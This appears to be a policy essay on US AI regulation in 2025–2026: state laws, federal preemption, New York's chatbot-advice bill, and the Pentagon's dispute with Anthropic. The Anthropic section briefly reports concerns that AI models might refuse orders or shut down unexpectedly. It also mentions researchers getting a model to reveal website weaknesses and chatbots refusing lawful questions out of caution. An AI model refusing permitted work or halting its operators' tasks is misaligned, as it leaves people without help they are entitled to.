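Texas's AI law prohibits intentional discrimination, and a skewed result alone doesn't prove intent. In Illinois, an employer breaks the law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and it must tell applicants and employees that it uses AI. Both laws took effect in January 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). Colorado's original law would have gone furthest, requiring documentation from the developer, impact assessments, and reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, all before anyone had complained.

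The company and its customers could have complied with all three laws at once. The company would have built and documented the program to Colorado's standard and helped its Illinois customers with the notice. The laws differ but do not conflict, so the company has no need to withdraw. However, it does need legal advice on three statutes, and much of its work for Colorado would have shaped the product it sold in Texas. This adds costs that would burden a small vendor more than a large one.

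Nevada and Illinois have effectively banned AI help with mental healthcare, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*. A company can withdraw such a service there and keep selling it elsewhere, so residents of those two states bear most of the loss.

Laws on frontier models have sometimes converged. New York's proposed RAISE Act originally included safety plans and outside audits, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace the bill's text with the wording of California's SB 53. Illinois then went further than either state, with a new framework that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* described in July 2026 as the strongest in the country.

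### The moratorium and the executive order

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a huge package of mostly unrelated measures. On June 25, while the Senate was considering the bill, Representative McCormick spoke with Mittelsteadt at Cato. Cato had advertised a one-hour conversation that would also cover export controls on AI. Mittelsteadt had published his post on the safety risks of a patchwork of state laws on June 24, but what McCormick said is harder to reconstruct.

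On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. A five-year compromise had already failed to win enough support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

The proposal was so hard to defend partly because it offered no federal rule to replace the state ones. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unprecedented in substance and scope, but notes that Congress has used preemption to deregulate before. In 1978, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while reducing federal control of the same things.

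The moratorium also faced a constitutional difficulty. Hung (2026) examines it under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from simply ordering states to legislate or refrain from legislating. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that, under Supreme Court precedent, valid preemption must come with a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Defenders of a moratorium could reply that the Court has accepted the airline law because it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and that a carefully written moratorium might give AI companies a similar right.

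In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and encouraged agencies to consider withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The department announced a task force for the lawsuits in January 2026, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*.

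An order of this kind can't repeal a state law, but it can direct lawyers to challenge one in court, where they must show that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Recent precedent makes the patchwork argument difficult to win in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state can evidently have a large effect on a national market without violating the Constitution.

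The Cato post had anticipated some of this while the order was still a draft. It warned that a later president could easily revoke an order, and that an order would leave most state laws in place unless the government won in court. It also objected to "legislation" by executive order under any administration, including that of a president who shared Cato's aim.

The White House soon declared itself "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI transparency bill in Utah. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* described the bill as fairly light-touch, which made it an odd first target if the aim was to stop burdensome rules.

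### Can a libertarian favour federal preemption?

Libertarians usually want the federal government to do less. They tend to like competition between states, because people and companies can leave a state whose rules they dislike. Some conservatives opposed preemption as federal overreach. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, called that concern understandable but agreed with the case against state AI laws.

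The Cato post's answer is that AI is almost always interstate commerce, which the Constitution allows Congress to regulate. States would keep control of matters within their borders, such as their own agencies' use of AI, and could still enforce general laws against fraud and discrimination. A better argument concerns incentives. Competition among states discourages bad laws when a state's own residents bear the cost. If California can pass much of the cost to people elsewhere, who can't vote there, its legislators have less reason to be careful.

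Still, the argument that AI is interstate commerce supports a federal licensing system as readily as a federal ban on state licensing. Once Congress has preempted state laws, a later Congress can replace a light national rule with a heavy one, and companies can't escape it by moving to a state like Texas. The Cato post covers part of this danger in its warning against preemption that gives federal agencies more unchecked authority.

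A plain moratorium avoids the problem for a while and fits libertarian principles better than a federal regulatory code does, but the Senate rejected that version by 99 votes to 1. To pass, preemption will probably have to include federal rules, so libertarians must decide how much federal regulation they would accept in exchange for fewer state laws.

*Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence*, an article in the Washington Examiner, suggests that states could also make their laws uniform without Congress by coordinating voluntarily, as they did with the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions. New York's borrowing from SB 53 is an informal example. Voluntary coordination leaves power with the states but can't bind a state that wants different rules, as Illinois did.

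### When differing laws justify preemption

Differences between state laws have rarely been enough to make Congress act. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at earlier technologies and found that Congress usually preempts state laws only where there is a national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. When it does preempt them, it usually also sets a federal rule.

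Cars are a good example. California limited vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers at first argued that the state was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering rules. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and overrode most state standards in 1967, but it let California seek permission to keep stricter rules, which left two standards that the industry could accept.

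A single state can also provoke Congress, as Vermont did when it required labels on genetically modified food. Vermont's rule was an outlier, many experts thought it mistaken, and other states looked likely to follow. Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in September 2025 that Colorado's AI law arguably met the first two conditions but not the third. They concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for the time being, though they saw a stronger case for federal rules on model development.

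Later events support both parts of that judgement. Colorado retreated from the law that critics cited most often, while Illinois added a stricter framework for frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the best time for Congress to act is after state laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched. Frontier models may now have reached that point, which favours a federal safety law for those models but is a poor reason to displace state laws on hiring or political advertising.

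### Congress in late 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte, Cato's guest at the 2024 forum, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt at a compromise. It combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* as a sign that Congress was taking up its proper role, but reserved judgement on the details.

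Others wanted federal safety standards without such broad preemption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the proposal the best federal frontier safety framework yet, but "net-negative as written" because it displaced so many state laws. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked senators for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

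Cato's Juan Londono instead wanted a federal law that would override the state ones. In October he argued that experience with other digital technologies had shown a patchwork of state laws to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. After the midterm elections, he thought the president's veto created an opportunity because it would force the new Congress to pass something the White House could accept.

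By early December Congress was moving away from him. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
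- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models do to others. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore need federal approval and also have to comply with Illinois law, which from Londono's point of view is worse than either system alone.

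Londono's confidence in the veto may also be misplaced. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the White House may no longer insist on light regulation of the most powerful models. Even a veto would do little for Londono, because it would stop a federal law he dislikes without producing the preemptive one he wants, and state laws would stay in force.

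## Government control over what AI says and who may use it

Even without these bills, the federal government can control AI companies by attaching conditions to contracts, restricting exports, threatening companies or declaring them security risks. Cato's scholars argue that these methods endanger free speech because officials can use them against companies whose views or products they dislike.

The worry predates the Trump administration's return to office. In a June 2024 briefing paper, the Cato Institute (2024) called government mandates and restrictions on innovation the most significant threats to AI's "expressive power". It considered private bias a smaller problem, because people who disliked the apparent ideology of Google's Gemini could use a competitor's product; switching would not help if a government rule applied to every company.

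### Conduct, output and purchases

A law against breaking into computers governs conduct and applies whether or not the intruder uses AI. If chatbot output counts as speech, courts would be very suspicious of a law that forbids chatbots to discuss abortion, because it governs that output. A government agency that buys a chatbot for its own staff is acting as a customer and can ask for almost any features it likes.

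Even as a customer, the government can't freely use its contracts to punish speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said he had lost his county contract for criticising the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a buyer.

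Courts have not settled whether the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, is speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises an early ruling in which the judge wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The paper argues that if the judge was right, the government could dictate what models output. The argument doesn't require software to have rights, because developers choose how their models answer and users have their own interest in reading the answers.

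It is not always clear whether a law controls speech. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued over Colorado's original AI law, arguing that it would silence speech that conflicted with the state's viewpoint. The Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026) similarly warned of government control over the information people consume. This complaint is plausible for a chatbot that answers political questions but weak for a program that ranks job applicants, because the ranking mainly affects who gets an interview.

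### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

At a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, a view common at Cato. But he also promised that the administration would ensure American AI systems were "free from ideological bias" and that companies would build the most powerful ones in the United States with American chips.

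The Cato Institute presented Mittelsteadt's March 5 episode as a response to "speech-threatening and trade-restricting demands". His detailed reasoning is not on record, but Vance's first promise has a fairly clear problem. Someone has to decide what counts as bias, and if that person is an official, the promise to protect speech becomes a rule about what models may say.

The promise became purchasing policy in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Under the plan, agencies would contract only with developers whose language models were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Agencies that fund AI projects would also consider a state's AI rules when awarding money.

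Huddleston and Mittelsteadt discussed what the plan meant for American innovation on August 12, according to the Cato Institute. Mittelsteadt had already given his verdict in a statement that the Cato Institute released on the day of the plan. He welcomed:

- a search for onerous federal rules;
- support for developers of open-source AI;
- diplomacy to keep foreign markets open to American AI;
- more attention to cybersecurity, especially defence.

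He called the purchasing rule the plan's biggest error. He argued that objectivity is philosophically elusive and that technical efforts to contain perceived bias had not worked. If the policy did shape American models, foreign customers would not want products that reflected another government's whims. He also saw the funding provision as a mistaken attempt to revive the failed moratorium on state AI laws. The grants were probably too small to change state policy, so officials would just spend the money less well.

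The objection about foreign customers depends on whether companies make a separate version of their models for federal agencies. A developer that does can leave its public model unchanged, and the government is then a customer with its own requirements. If a second version costs too much, the government's terms will affect everyone who uses the model, and the purchasing rule will work much like a rule on output.

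### New York's bill on chatbot advice

The Cato Institute described Bourne and Huddleston's March 12, 2026 episode as a conversation about control, including what AI can say and who gets access to it. The episode covered a New York proposal to police chatbot advice, almost certainly Senate Bill S7263.

*New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains the bill's terms. A chatbot's "proprietor", meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it, could not let it give a "substantive" response that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine and many other professions. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and could also recover legal costs if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. A developer that only licensed its technology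 to the proprietor would be exempt, so a clinic would be liable for the chatbot on its website, but the company that licensed the technology to it would not.

Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that the bill applies an existing standard to chatbots. A person who impersonates a doctor and gives harmful advice commits a crime in New York. She wrote that chatbots have given users false medical licence numbers and that their misinformation has caused harm. According to Perkins Coie, the sponsors' memo also cites a warning from the American Psychological Association that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others.

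Whether such advice is protected speech depends on what the user asks. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. A chatbot that answers is giving the same kind of general information as a book on housing law, which anyone can write without a licence. If the tenant then uploads her lease and asks whether to withhold rent, the chatbot is applying the law to her case, which is much closer to what lawyers need a licence to do. The Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that speech doesn't lose protection merely because a professional says it, but that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech.

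The bill is therefore easier to defend for the second question than for the first. It may not even cover the first, since a person who answered it would not be practising law. But a company would have to predict where courts would draw the line, and the easiest response would be to make its chatbot refuse both questions. This would do the most harm to people who can't afford a lawyer.

The New York State Senate's official summary (2025) mentions only chatbots that impersonate professionals, and Gonzalez says users could still get general advice from a chatbot that doesn't present itself as one. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill's wording reaches far beyond impersonation. A ban on false claims to hold a licence would deal with the fake licence numbers and, as a rule against fraud, raise few free-speech problems.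 Supporters could reply that a wrong dose is just as dangerous when the chatbot never claimed to be a doctor. That danger is a good reason to make companies pay for careless medical advice, but it doesn't require a rule covering every licensed profession.

The bill left committee on a 6–0 vote, according to StateScoop. It has been with the Senate Rules Committee since June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and will lapse at the end of 2026 unless legislators pass it.

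### Public fear

Bourne and Huddleston also discussed the public fears that make restrictive AI policy more attractive to politicians. New York offers some evidence for this. On October 28, during her re-election campaign, Governor Hochul signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that the law came amid growing warnings about existential risk and frustration with Congress.

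Fear of AI doesn't always lead to new laws, however. After the election, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she thought the bill might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had also objected on constitutional grounds.

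In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) responded to public alarm in September by arguing that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. But people can want a rule for more modest reasons. The sponsors of the vetoed bill acted after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators, including both sponsors.

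### The dispute with Anthropic

The federal dispute had become public less than three weeks before Bourne and Huddleston discussed it. The Defense Department had been using Anthropic's Claude under a contract that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

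On February 27, the day before sustained American and Israeli attacks on Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On March 6, six days before the episode, his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government argues that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight, because a mission may fail and soldiers may die if a model does not carry out an order or stops working. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

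In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the law professor Thomas Lee argues that a classified contractor's public campaign to control how the Pentagon uses its product is not protected speech. He adds that even if it were, courts should defer to the president's command of military operations. Lee would leave limits on military AI to Congress, though he thinks procurement law already gives contractors strong protection and doubts that it authorised Hegseth's actions.

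These are good reasons to buy from another vendor, but *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) points out that the government did more than that. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump's order covered civilian agencies. The danger of a failed mission is no reason for a civilian agency to stop using Claude to summarise documents.

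Courts have disagreed over Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he made under two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority rejected the free-speech claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law lets the government blacklist.

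The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain for now, but the wider bans are blocked. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main warning, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, was that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

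### Export controls as a licence

In June the government used a different power against Anthropic. An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary testing for frontier models and stated that it created no licence requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify those users, so it shut both models down.

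The stated concern was security. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for Cato, Frazier (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 reveal weaknesses in websites. Frazier objected that the government had not announced its decision, that no company could have predicted it, and that export law may not cover AI models. The government had also taken no action against rivals with similar abilities.

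The digital rights group EFF added a free-speech objection. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that code is speech. Those cases concerned people who wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic was running a service that could help users find ways into computer systems, so the government has a better claim to be regulating conduct here than it had with encryption.

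By mid-July Fable was back with tighter safeguards, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called this a "licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than approval by an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which must at least give technical reasons and allow appeals.

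The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the left. It noted that a president could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. But it conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that the executive may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily.

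The episode is awkward for opponents of AI legislation because, with no statute covering dangerous models, alarmed officials used whatever powers they had. Londoño and Frazier both want Congress to write a clear process, which means accepting some federal regulation in exchange for limits on the officials who enforce it.

### Londoño's call for limits on government

A government threat can suppress speech even without a formal sanction. In *jawboning*, Masnick and Gellis explain that officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech but may not coerce it, and that victims of coercion have few remedies. In June, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz proposed the JAWBONE Act to address this kind of pressure.

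On October 20, Londoño (2026) argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies themselves. He wrote that policymakers had moved quickly to restrain frontier developers, but the power to punish them had few clear boundaries, which put constitutionally protected expression at risk. His July article suggests that he wants rules confined to significant risks, with oversight of the officials who apply them.

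Published reasons and a right of appeal would have helped Anthropic in June, when the government disclosed almost nothing. They might have helped less in the Pentagon dispute, because Hegseth acted under a statute and Anthropic was heard in court, where two of the three judges sided with him. To protect a company in that position, Congress would also have to define a supply-chain risk narrowly enough to exclude an openly stated refusal.
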